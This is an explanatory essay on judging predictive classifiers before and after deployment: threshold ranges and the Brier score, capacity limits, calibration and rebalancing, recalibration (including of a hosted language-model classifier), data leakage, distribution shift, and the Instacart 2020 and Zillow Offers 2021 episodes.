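The Brier score already averages over thresholds. Up to a constant factor, it is the average loss when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, had argued that this makes it a bad guide. They imagined a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed but easy to cure, along with two tests:

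| | Test with 50% recall, 95% specificity | Test with 95% recall, 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 59% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |

The test that misses half of the patients gets the better Brier score. But at a 5% threshold, using it is worse than treating everyone without testing, which would have a net benefit of 0.158.

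Flores and colleagues accept the example but blame the range of thresholds. No doctor would wait for an 80% risk before giving a harmless cure, so thresholds like that shouldn't count. The range also matters for the subscription company. If the price of an offer could be anything from $0 to $60, which covers every threshold from 0 to 1, Model C has the best average profit, at $15,000. If the price could plausibly be between $6 and $18, Model B averages $102,000, Model A $78,000 and Model C $42,000. The wider average favours Model C because it includes $50 offers that the company would never send.

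Flores and colleagues propose a "bounded" Brier score. For thresholds between 10% and 30%, the analyst raises every score below 10% to 10% and lowers every score above 30% to 30%, because a customer who scores 80% and one who scores 95% would both get an offer at any threshold in that range. The analyst then calculates the average squared error, subtracts the error that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range. When Flores and colleagues reran the examples from Assel and colleagues, the bounded score ranked the tests much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did. The two groups now disagree mainly about whether one threshold or a range gives the better summary.

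The choice of threshold range can change which model scores best. Guidelines disagree on how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of them tuned for a 2% threshold. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the rest, but the best bounded score, about 18% lower than the others. All four ranked patients only a little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, so the example is better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that any of these models is good.

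The method also assumes that acting on a case costs the same whether or not the case is real. The company's flat $10 offer meets that condition. A discount probably wouldn't, because nearly all the loyal customers would take it but only some of the leavers would.

### When staff can handle only so many cases

Averaging over thresholds makes little sense for a team that can make exactly 1,500 calls. Flores and colleagues themselves recommend measures such as precision among the 1,500 highest-scored customers here. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) argue that the aim in such cases is to find as many real cases as possible within a fixed number of flags, and that accuracy, AUC and F1 don't measure this.

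A proposed version of recall discounts flags that nobody can follow up. It assumes that if a model flags more cases than staff can handle, they pick from the list at random. With 1,500 calls, the company would reach a quarter of Model A's 6,000 flagged customers, so the model's effective recall falls from 50% to 12.5%. Model B's falls from 90% to 9.6%, while Model C keeps its 20%. Profits would be $45,000 with Model C, $22,500 with Model A and about $14,000 with Model B. Model C, otherwise the least profitable, therefore becomes the best choice when the team is small. However, assuming random picking is unfair to models with long lists, because a team that has the scores would call the highest-scored customers first. The fair comparison would then be between each model's top 1,500.

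Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) make a similar correction to net benefit in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. They calculate how much net benefit a hospital could achieve with, for example, only three free intensive-care beds, and find that accounting for this limit changes the best way to allocate the beds.

Staff may also set a minimum precision, because they stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of critical-care doctors in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alerts should be real. The paper's measure therefore combines unequal error costs with a minimum precision and a maximum number of alerts. Model B has a precision of 32%, so it would only just meet the doctors' median threshold.

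Knowing a service's capacity is not always enough to set the threshold for flagging people. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers 100 people, each with a 10% chance of asking for a service, or 60% if an algorithm flags them. If there are 40 places, the best policy is to flag the top 60 people, which produces 40 requests. If there are 10 places, flagging nobody would still fill them, but the best policy is to flag the top 30. That produces about 25 requests, and more of the places go to people who need them. In a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, a model with an AUC of 0.806 served up to 22.8% more real cases than one with an AUC of 0.826, with each at its best threshold.

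Even organisations with a firm limit on how many cases they can check may not want to judge a model at a single cut-off. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, trained models to spot money laundering in claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. The insurer wouldn't disclose how many claims its investigators could check but considered 2–6% realistic. The researchers therefore measured recall, the share of laundering cases found, among the 2%, 4% and 6% of claims the model ranked highest, and averaged the three with double weight on the middle one. With only 148 laundering cases in the data, the average was also steadier than the result at any single cut-off. The best model's average was nearly two thirds.

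## Scores that are not probabilities

Under the break-even rule, the subscription company should make an offer to any customer whose chance of leaving is above 1/6. A model's score looks like a probability, but developers can train, test and sell the model without anyone checking that the score is one. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted event happens. For example, about 80% of the customers it scores at 0.8 leave, and about 10% of those it scores at 0.1 leave.

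Accuracy and AUC can both be perfect when calibration is terrible, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and accuracy only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to every subscriber who goes on to leave and 0.4 to every subscriber who stays. It ranks customers perfectly, so its AUC is 1, and at a threshold of 0.5 it is 100% accurate. But its scores add up to 41,000 expected leavers, and only 5,000 people leave. A manager who treated the scores as probabilities would conclude that every customer was above the break-even point, send 100,000 offers and lose $700,000.

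### Measuring calibration

Suppose the company buys Model D, which gives only four different scores (to keep the sums short). Its AUC is a respectable 0.88.

| Model D's score | Customers | Left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,800 | 1,900 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 9,200 | 1,600 | 17.4% |
| 0.50 | 22,500 | 1,125 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 64,500 | 375 | 0.6% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where scores and leaving rates are equal. All four of Model D's points lie below it, because the scores are higher than the leaving rates.

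Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. Developers sort cases into bins by score, measure the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Model D's gaps are 45, 62.6, 45 and 9.4 percentage points, so its ECE is 23.7 points, or 0.237.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If a model scored every customer at 0.05, its ECE at this company would be zero, but the retention team couldn't use the scores to decide whom to call. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe such a forecast as "perfectly calibrated but useless". ECE also depends on the bins. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared two versions of a random forest, a common type of model. With ten bins, both had an ECE of 0.032, but with fifteen bins,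 one had 0.042 and the other 0.035.

The Brier score (the average squared error) avoids bins and rewards useful forecasts. If b is the base rate, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b × (1 − b)

Here calibration error is the average squared gap between each score and the leaving rate at that score. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those leaving rates and the base rate, so it is larger when the model separates leavers from stayers well. Model D's Brier score is 0.0950 − 0.0104 + 0.0475, or about 0.132. Scoring everyone at 0.05 would give a much better result, 0.0475. If the company replaced Model D's four scores with the leaving rates in the table, the calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.037, while the ranking would stay the same.

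Because the Brier score combines these parts, a buyer can't tell from the total whether a model is badly calibrated. Both the Brier score and ECE can also be low when miscalibration greatly reduces profit. Polas (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, tested models on five telecom datasets, three of them from real operators. In data from Orange, where 7.3% of customers left, scores from a pretrained model called TabICL v2 were on average 2.1 percentage points too low. Its ECE was only 0.023, and its Brier score was 0.0642, against 0.0637 for the best conventional model. But across nine combinations of customer value and offer cost, a campaign that contacted every customer above the break-even point would have lost a median of 15.7% of the profit available from the best cut-off on the same ranking, compared with 8.2% for the conventional model.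 At a US carrier where 28.8% of customers left, TabICL v2 had a similar ECE, 0.019, but the loss was only 0.6%, because an error of about two points matters far less when more customers leave.

### Training on rebalanced data

Model D's scores are too high because its training data was rebalanced, which is a common practice. Developers often worry that a program will learn little about leavers if only 5% of its examples left, so they change the data until half the examples are leavers. They can discard stayers (undersampling), copy leavers (oversampling), or create artificial leavers by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). The program then scores customers as if half of all customers leave.

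Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) examined this in logistic regression, a standard statistical model, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, they found that all three kinds of rebalancing made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome and did not improve AUC. Rebalancing gave a better balance of recall and specificity, but moving the threshold achieved the same. The review also cites a 2024 project that developed 1,566 prediction models on four health databases. In that project, over- and undersampling generally did not raise AUC and led to overestimated risks. None of the 71 empirical studies that the review collected reports a calibration measure.

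Developers who check only F1 and AUC can miss the problem. In Liu's results, averaged over five datasets and two types of model, undersampling raised F1 from 0.530 to 0.555 and lowered AUC only from 0.850 to 0.839, but it raised ECE from 0.052 to 0.186. SMOTE raised ECE only to 0.061. The largest increase was on a dataset with 70 non-cases for every case, where undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395.

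Liu blames that extreme figure mainly on the tiny training set of about 50 examples, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But the control also used rebalanced data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the small sample or the false base rate caused the error. A model that learned nothing from evenly split data would score everyone near 0.5, which on this dataset would give an ECE of about 0.49. The false base rate alone could therefore explain the result.

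The newest models have the same problem. TabPFN-3.5, another pretrained model in Polas's comparison, predicts directly from a table of past customers. When Polas gave it equal numbers of leavers and stayers from the Orange data, its average score rose to about 43%, and its AUC fell slightly, from 0.748 to 0.736.

### Correcting the odds

A developer who knows both base rates can undo the distortion. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. To train Model D on 5,000 leavers and 5,000 stayers, its developers kept every leaver and only one in 19 of the 95,000 stayers. That multiplied the odds of leaving by 19 for every type of customer, so the correction divides them by 19:

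true odds = raw odds × (true base-rate odds / training base-rate odds) = raw odds × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.5 / 0.5) = raw odds / 19

A raw score of 0.8 has odds of 4. Dividing by 19 gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 0.17, as in Model D's table. The break-even probability of 1/6 has odds of 0.2, which correspond to raw odds of 3.8 and a raw score of about 0.79. The company should therefore send offers to customers with raw scores above that threshold. If it treats the raw scores as probabilities, it will use 1/6 as the threshold instead.

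| Threshold on Model D's raw score | Offers sent | Leavers reached | Cost of offers | Value of customers kept | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 13,000 | 3,500 | $130,000 | $210,000 | $80,000 |
| 1/6 | 35,500 | 4,625 | $355,000 | $277,500 | −$77,500 |

The mistake nearly triples spending on offers and turns a profit into a loss. The loss would surprise the finance department, because the raw scores imply that 22,220 of the 35,500 customers will leave and that profit will be about $978,000.

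The correction needs no new labelled cases, but it works only if the raw scores were right for the rebalanced data and rebalancing changed nothing but the mix of leavers and stayers. SMOTE breaks the second condition because it adds artificial customers. When Liu applied the formula to gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while a correction fitted to labelled cases reduced it to 0.026. Liu suspects the artificial cases, but the bigger problem was probably that the raw scores were wrong for the rebalanced data. The same type of model had an ECE of 0.082 without rebalancing, and the formula corrects only errors caused by the change in base rate.

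### Recalibration with labelled cases

If developers don't know the source of the error, they can fit a correction to cases with known outcomes. The model must not have trained on these cases, and they must appear in their natural proportions.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The base-rate correction is the special case in which a = 1 and b is minus the logarithm of 19. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with modest amounts of data, but it can correct only errors that fit its formula. Temperature scaling, popular for neural networks, fits a alone and sets b to zero. A raw score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the value of a. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct Model D, where 5% of customers who score 0.5 leave. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of a formula. It sorts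 customers by score and merges neighbouring groups until the leaving rate never falls as the score rises. It can correct any error that keeps customers in the right order, but it needs more data because it estimates each step from only some of the cases.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, compared isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling on a public dataset of about 7,000 fictional telecom customers. Roy fitted the corrections on roughly 1,100 customers, some 300 of whom had left. The two worst-calibrated models, a balanced random forest and CatBoost, had ECEs of about 0.11. Isotonic regression reduced both to about 0.03 and Platt scaling to about 0.04, while temperature scaling made both slightly worse. Roy attributes this to scores bunched at the two extremes, but a simpler explanation may be that temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Platt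 scaling also worsened a model that was already well calibrated, raising its ECE from 0.030 to 0.046.

The number of leavers in the sample matters more than its total size. At a 5% base rate, the subscription company would need 6,000 labelled customers to get 300 leavers, and it would have to wait a quarter for the outcomes. A larger sample may still be too small for isotonic regression. Polas used 10,000 Orange customers, about 730 of them leavers, to recalibrate each model. For TabICL v2, the share of profit lost fell from 15.7% to 7.5% with isotonic regression and to 6.3% with Platt scaling. For a fast version of TabPFN-3.5 that was already well calibrated, isotonic regression raised the loss from 5.4% to 8.2%.

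A correction fitted to everyone can also be wrong for particular groups. Li and colleagues note that image classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. A single correction can fix the overall average while widening the gap between classes, so Li and colleagues fit a separate correction for each class. This leaves even fewer labelled cases for fitting the rare class's correction. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* also describes 2025 simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage from rebalancing.

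### Language models and changing base rates

A deployer can now buy a classifier that needs no training data. Jev, a hosted model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe describes these probabilities as calibrated. Deployers can also get a probability for each answer from an ordinary language model by restricting its next word to the permitted answers.

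Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 37 public datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. When Jev had to choose one answer from a list, its pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028, with larger errors on tasks where it was often wrong. It was much less well calibrated on sets of yes/no questions about mostly rare labels, where it gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9% but the true rate was 4.1%. Churn and fraud are also rare, so this result is more relevant to most deployers. Jev still ranked these cases well. On a task of spotting unfair contract terms, setting thresholds with 1,000 labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

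Open models are not consistently better calibrated than Jev. Averaged over 33 datasets, Qwen3.8-27B had nearly the same ECE as Jev (0.075 against 0.074), while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B did worse, at 0.184. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports better calibration from unmodified open models than from Jev on the paper's own benchmark, so the comparison depends on the tasks.

In *Beyond Ranking* (2026), Zhuang, Ma and colleagues compared Jev's scores with human judgments of whether a passage answered a search query. Only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. The team recalibrated the scores by fitting Platt scaling to 2,257 judged passages from a 2019 test collection, then applied the same correction to a 2021 collection. Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100 and its Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147, while its AUC stayed at 0.861. But on four collections from other subject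 areas, the correction raised its average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214. A provider's recalibration may therefore improve scores on later cases of the same kind but make them worse in another business.

A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the base rate changes. If churn at the subscription company rose from 5% to 10% and the characteristics of leavers and stayers did not change, a customer whose correct probability had been 17% would now have a probability of 31%, by the same odds formula, but the model would still return 17%.

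Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, simulated changes of this kind. They took five labelled text datasets, covering customer requests, financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question, and resampled the test cases to produce 50 class mixes. They compared Jev with DeBERTa, a smaller language model they had trained on each task. Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one dataset, financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 points. Over 2,000 simulated mixes, the average difference was at most one point on any dataset.

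Jev's calibration errors before any shift in the data were a much bigger problem. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 0.007 on one set of customer requests and 0.279 on hate speech. On hate speech, Jev gave 45.5% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. The reliability of Jev's confidence scores on one task is therefore a poor guide to their reliability on another.

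Iqbal and colleagues also tried to correct for the new mix of classes without labels. Their method estimates the new class frequencies from the model's average scores, corrects each score with the odds formula, and repeats until the estimate settles. On hate speech, this reduced Jev's ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Combining the method with recalibration on labelled cases reduced ECE to 0.071. Temperature scaling alone transferred poorly. In 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, it left ECE rising more under shift than it did for the raw scores.

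These results are only mildly reassuring for a churn model. The study's ECE assesses only the model's top answer, but a retention team needs to know whether a 10% risk is really 10%. The hosted model's probabilities also varied between runs. When the researchers sent the same 500 cases per dataset to Jev four times, its top answer almost always stayed the same, but individual probabilities moved by up to 0.29. A customer with a score near the break-even point could therefore get an offer after one run but not after another.

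### When ranking is enough

Poor calibration doesn't matter to a retention manager who always phones the 6,000 highest-scored customers, because the list depends only on the order of the scores, and any correction that keeps the order gives the same list. Poor calibration may do little harm even when the company uses a threshold. In Polas's four datasets other than Orange, acting on uncorrected scores lost at most 3.1% of the available profit. Zhuang and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they used Jev's probabilities to decide how many passages to return for each search. F1 was 0.618 with the raw scores and 0.638 after recalibration, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten passages.

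A company can also choose its threshold by trial, using the cut-off that would have earned the most on last quarter's customers. Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that a model needs to be right only around the threshold, with customers above it leaving more often than the break-even rate and those below it less often. But this takes labelled cases too, and the company must repeat the trial whenever the cost of an offer changes. With calibrated scores, it only has to recalculate the break-even probability.

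Ranking is not enough when the company has to set the budget. Model D's raw scores add up to 28,670 expected leavers, nearly six times the real number, so a manager who used them to plan next quarter's offers would ask for far too much money.

It also fails when customers are worth different amounts. Suppose one customer is worth $100 and has a raw score of 0.95, and another is worth $250 and has a raw score of 0.8. If 30% of would-be leavers accept an offer, the expected returns based on the raw scores are $28.50 and $60, so the second customer looks much better. But the true probabilities of leaving are 50% and 17.4%, which give expected returns of $15 and about $13. Correcting the scores changes which customer should be called first, even though it doesn't change the order of the scores.

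Comparing scores across segments causes the same problem. If the company trains separate models for monthly subscribers, of whom 10% leave, and annual subscribers, of whom 1% leave, and rebalances the data for both, a score of 0.8 means a 31% chance of leaving for a monthly subscriber and a 4% chance for an annual one. A team that merged the two lists and called customers in order of score would give both the same priority, even though only the monthly subscriber is worth an offer at the company's usual prices.

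## Test data that differ from the deployer's cases

Precision, net benefit and calibration, like accuracy, come from tests on past cases that may not resemble the deployer's own. A test can be a poor guide from the start or become one after the provider makes the claim. A buyer can look for faults in the test before signing a contract, but can find later changes only by checking the system's predictions while using it.

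### Leakage

Leakage happens when a model has information in the test that it won't have in use. Suppose developers build a churn model from the company's database at the end of the quarter, and one column gives the date of each customer's last call to the cancellation desk. Nearly all the customers who left have a recent date there and hardly any of the others do, so the model relies on that column and scores 99% in the test. But the company needs its predictions at the start of a quarter, when the people who are going to leave haven't called yet, so the model flags nobody. Its accuracy drops to 95.0%, the same as the "nobody leaves" rule, and a manager who watched only accuracy would see a fairly small dip.

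Test cases can also leak into the training data. If the database has one record per customer per quarter, a random split will put some of a customer's records in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by matching customers it has already seen, but it will do worse on new ones.

### Shortcuts in a fake-news dataset

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found both kinds of leakage in a public dataset on which researchers routinely report accuracy above 98% in detecting fake news. When Verma split the articles at random, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. A model that read only each article's subject label got every answer right, because the real and fake articles used different labels. The dataset also has a fault that is harder to remove, which is that all 21,417 real articles came from one news agency,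 Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in one dataset but not in general. Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, and a simple model's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. After Verma also deleted the thousand most predictive words, it was still 0.926. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages. The model was mostly distinguishing between publishers' house styles, and more cleaning would not have changed that.

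Verma then trained the best simple model on some subjects and tested it on others. The real articles in the new test were world news instead of US politics, and the fake ones came from different sections.

| | Random test | Topic-separated test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 |
| Recall | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Share of real articles wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 5.5% |
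| Precision | 99.3% | 70.1% |

A provider could still truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.987, but 30% of the articles that the model called fake were real. Verma attributes most of the drop in performance to the lower share of fake articles and a threshold that no longer suited it, because F1 rises from 0.807 to 0.943 when the test set again contains 46% fakes.

Precision fell to 70% only because both the base rate and the error rates changed. If only the base rate had changed, precision would still have been about 96%, and if only the error rates had changed, it would have been about 94%. A careful buyer who calculated precision from its own base rate and the random test's recall and specificity would therefore have expected about 96%.

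DistilBERT, a small language model, is more powerful than the simple model but did worse on the topic-separated test, where it called nearly everything fake and had a precision of 15%. A business comparing the two by their random-test scores would have chosen DistilBERT, because its F1 was 0.999 against the simple model's 0.991. DistilBERT's developers would have had no warning either, because its F1 was 0.9995 on held-back articles from the training subjects.

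Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance, and every model was less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the difference in length may explain part of this failure.

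The same fault can arise in a business. Suppose a provider of churn software pools records from two clients, one of which supplies most of the customers who left. A model can then score well by identifying which client a record came from, perhaps from the postcode format, but this won't help it predict churn at a third company.

### Leaving out the hard cases

A provider can raise a model's test results without improving the model by leaving out cases that it tends to get wrong. Take Model D from the previous section, at the corrected threshold where the company sends 13,000 offers. Tested on all 100,000 customers, it is 89.0% accurate and finds 70% of the leavers. Suppose the provider treats the middle scores, 0.5 and 0.8, as "inconclusive" and tests the model only on the other customers. Accuracy rises to 96.7%, and the model finds 83.5% of the leavers in the test. But the test now leaves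 out about a third of the customers, including more than half of the leavers.

Exclusions from the test data are often not obvious. Developers may drop customers with missing data, customers who joined too recently to have a history, or cases that the people labelling the data disagreed on. Each choice can be sensible during development, but the deployer still has to make decisions about these cases.

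Some systems are designed to decide the clear cases and pass the rest to staff. Accuracy on the clear cases is a fair measure of the automated part, as long as the provider also reports what share of cases the system decides. A system that decides half of the cases with 99% accuracy leaves the other half, probably the harder one, to staff.

### A test on somebody else's customers

A test may be complete and free of data leakage but use the wrong population. The US Federal Trade Commission made this complaint about Workado, alleging that its detector of AI-written text was trained only on academic writing.

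A benchmark can mislead buyers about which product will work best on their own cases, as well as about how accurate each product will be. Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how MIT researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting, such as chest X-rays from one hospital, and ran them on data from another. They then searched the second set for cases on which the models that had done best in the first setting did worst. Depending on the data, these cases made up between 6% and 75% of the second set, even though the average over the whole set still looked good.

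One explanation is that models learn shortcuts. If one hospital puts a particular mark on the X-rays of patients with a certain illness, a model may rely on the mark and miss the illness at a hospital that doesn't use it. The researchers searched for these groups, so the ranking would not necessarily reverse in a typical group of patients. Still, a deployer comparing two products on its own data should also compare them within the groups it cares about, such as new and long-standing customers.

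### Three kinds of change after purchase

A model that passes a fair test can become less useful when the data it is used on differ from the test data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift and distinguish three main kinds. The examples below start from Model A as tested, with 94.0% accuracy and a profit of $90,000 a quarter.

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of customers changes but each type of customer remains as likely to leave as before. Suppose 20,000 of the company's subscribers joined within the last year and 13% of them leave each quarter, compared with 3% of the other 80,000. Model A correctly predicts the outcome for 82% of the new subscribers and 97% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 94%. The company then runs a big advertising campaign, and new subscribers grow to half of its customers.

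Base-rate shift occurs when the share of customers who leave changes, but leavers and stayers each look the same as before. For example, a rival that attracted customers of every kind closes, and the share who leave in a quarter falls from 5% to 2%. If the company knows the new rate, it can correct calibrated scores with the odds formula.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the facts about a customer and the outcome. Suppose heavy users were always the most loyal customers until a competitor launched a product designed for them. The company's customers look the same as before, 5% of them still leave, and Model A still flags 6,000 people. But only 1,000 of the flagged customers now leave, because many of the customers who leave are heavy users with low scores.

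| | Accuracy | Precision | Profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 94.0% | 41.7% | $90,000 |
| Covariate shift | 89.5% | 37.7% | $127,500 |
| Base-rate shift | 95.4% | 21.7% | $13,900 |
| Concept drift | 91.0% | 16.7% | $0 |

Accuracy is a poor warning sign for these changes. It falls most after the advertising campaign, even though the model becomes more profitable because there are more departing customers to retain. It rises when the rival closes, even though most of the profit disappears. With concept drift, it drops by only three points, although the list of flagged customers now earns nothing.

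Real changes rarely fit just one of these definitions. The advertising campaign also raises the share of customers who leave, from 5% to 8%, and low introductory prices might attract people who behave differently from earlier new subscribers. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because a new base rate may need only a corrected score or threshold, while concept drift needs new training data.

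### When the deployer's actions change the outcome

A churn model can also look less accurate when it helps a company keep customers. Model A flags 2,500 customers who would otherwise leave, and the company sends them offers. If 30% accept, 750 stay, and anyone checking the model later would count them as false alarms because the database shows that they stayed. Measured precision is then 1,750 out of 6,000 flagged customers, or 29.2%, instead of the true 41.7%.

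The problem gets worse if the company retrains the model on these records. The new model will learn that customers like those 750 tend to stay, so it will give them lower scores and stop flagging some of them. The customers it no longer flags will get no offer and will leave.

The usual remedy is to choose some flagged customers at random and send them nothing. If the company withholds the offer from 600 of the 6,000, about 250 of them should leave, which gives an estimate of precision to within about four percentage points. At the company's usual prices, this costs about $9,000 a quarter in lost profit. The developers can also retrain the model on these customers, whose outcomes no offer has changed.

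A deployer's actions can also hide a model's mistakes. If an insurer investigates only the claims its model flags, it will discover very little fraud among the rest, and the model will appear to have found nearly all the fraud. Checking a small random sample of unflagged claims would show how much the model misses.

### Instacart in March 2020

Instacart's shoppers collect groceries from ordinary stores for customers who order through an app. The stores don't reserve items for Instacart, so the company uses a model to estimate the chance that each item will be on the shelf when the shopper arrives. In mid-March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), the company's accuracy measure for the model's predictions fell from 93%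 to 61%, so the share of misses rose more than fivefold.

This was mainly concept drift. A store that had rarely run out of toilet paper could now sell out in a morning, so the same facts about the item, the store and the day of the week implied a much lower chance of finding it. Vanian describes the measure only loosely, as a way to evaluate how many items shoppers find. If it is the share of items shoppers found among those predicted to be in stock, it is precision, not accuracy.

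The engineers had trained the model on several weeks of data, most of which was now out of date. They cut this to ten days at most, accepting less data so that it would be more recent, and had the model update its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By early June the measure was back to about 85%.

Instacart later described another part of the response on its company blog. Its models needed many new observations to adjust to sudden changes, and in the meantime the old thresholds no longer suited the conditions. So the company learned to change the thresholds without retraining the models, and to set different ones for different retailers, places and types of product. A higher threshold means fewer missing items in each order, but the app also hides more items that are on the shelf. Instacart gets no feedback on the hidden items, because nobody orders them and so shoppers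 don't report whether they are there.

Instacart could respond within weeks because shoppers mark each item as found or not found, usually within hours of the prediction. If the subscription company's model had failed in the same week, the company might not have had the full evidence until the end of June.

### Zillow Offers in 2021

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimated value, the Zestimate, for most homes in the country. In 2018 it started a business, Zillow Offers, that bought homes to renovate and resell at a profit. Investors later sued the company over its statements about this business. According to the trial court's summary of their complaint, reproduced in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, Zillow had told investors that its experience with pricing algorithms gave it an advantage.

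Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that were not. Half of the estimates in each group were off by less than the median.

Zillow Offers needed a different kind of accuracy because it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, allowing time to renovate each home before selling it (Fortune, 2021). On a November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had used historical data and many simulations to set a target of staying within two percentage points of break-even. Its results went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

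The business was growing quickly when this happened. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, it wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It also announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut its workforce by about a quarter. The write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million.

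The median error was a poor guide to this decision for several reasons.

- It describes estimates of what a home is worth now, and Zillow needed to know what it would sell for months later.

- It says nothing about whether the errors point the same way. If each home's error were independent, 9,680 purchases would nearly cancel them out, and even typical errors of 10% per home would leave the average wrong by only about 0.1 points. But a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every home at once, and buying more homes doesn't help.

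- It covers homes in general, while Zillow bought only from owners who accepted its offer. It told investors that this was about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for one. Suppose half of a buyer's offers are 7% too high and half are 7% too low, so that they are right on average. If owners know roughly what their homes are worth and accept only the high offers, the buyer overpays by 7% every time.

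- It was large compared with the margin. Most of the homes in question were probably not yet on the market, so 7.26% is the more relevant of the two figures. On a home worth $387,600, the average price at which Zillow sold homes that year, it comes to about $28,000, while the target of two percentage points allowed less than $8,000.

### Rival explanations of Zillow's losses

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the call that the errors had been far more volatile, in both directions, than the company had thought possible, and mentioned the pandemic and the rapid rise in house prices that followed. But two weeks earlier the company had said it was pausing purchases because of a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labour and materials. The annual report lists both problems, which are connected because repair delays leave the company exposed to changes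 in house prices for longer.

In their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), the investors blamed Zillow's management. They allege that managers decided the model was pricing homes too low and causing the company to miss its purchase targets. The managers then launched Project Ketchup, a programme to catch up with competitors. According to the trial court's summary of the allegations, they raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow caused its own backlog by cutting what it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less of its work.

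Outside evidence fits the claim that Zillow overpaid. Kahn (2021) reports in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* that Bank of America analyzed more than 300 homes Zillow was trying to sell. On average, Zillow would lose 2% if it got its asking price. In Austin, its asking prices were 7% below what it had paid, but the gap was not this large everywhere. The analysis doesn't show whether the algorithm or the managers set the purchase prices too high.

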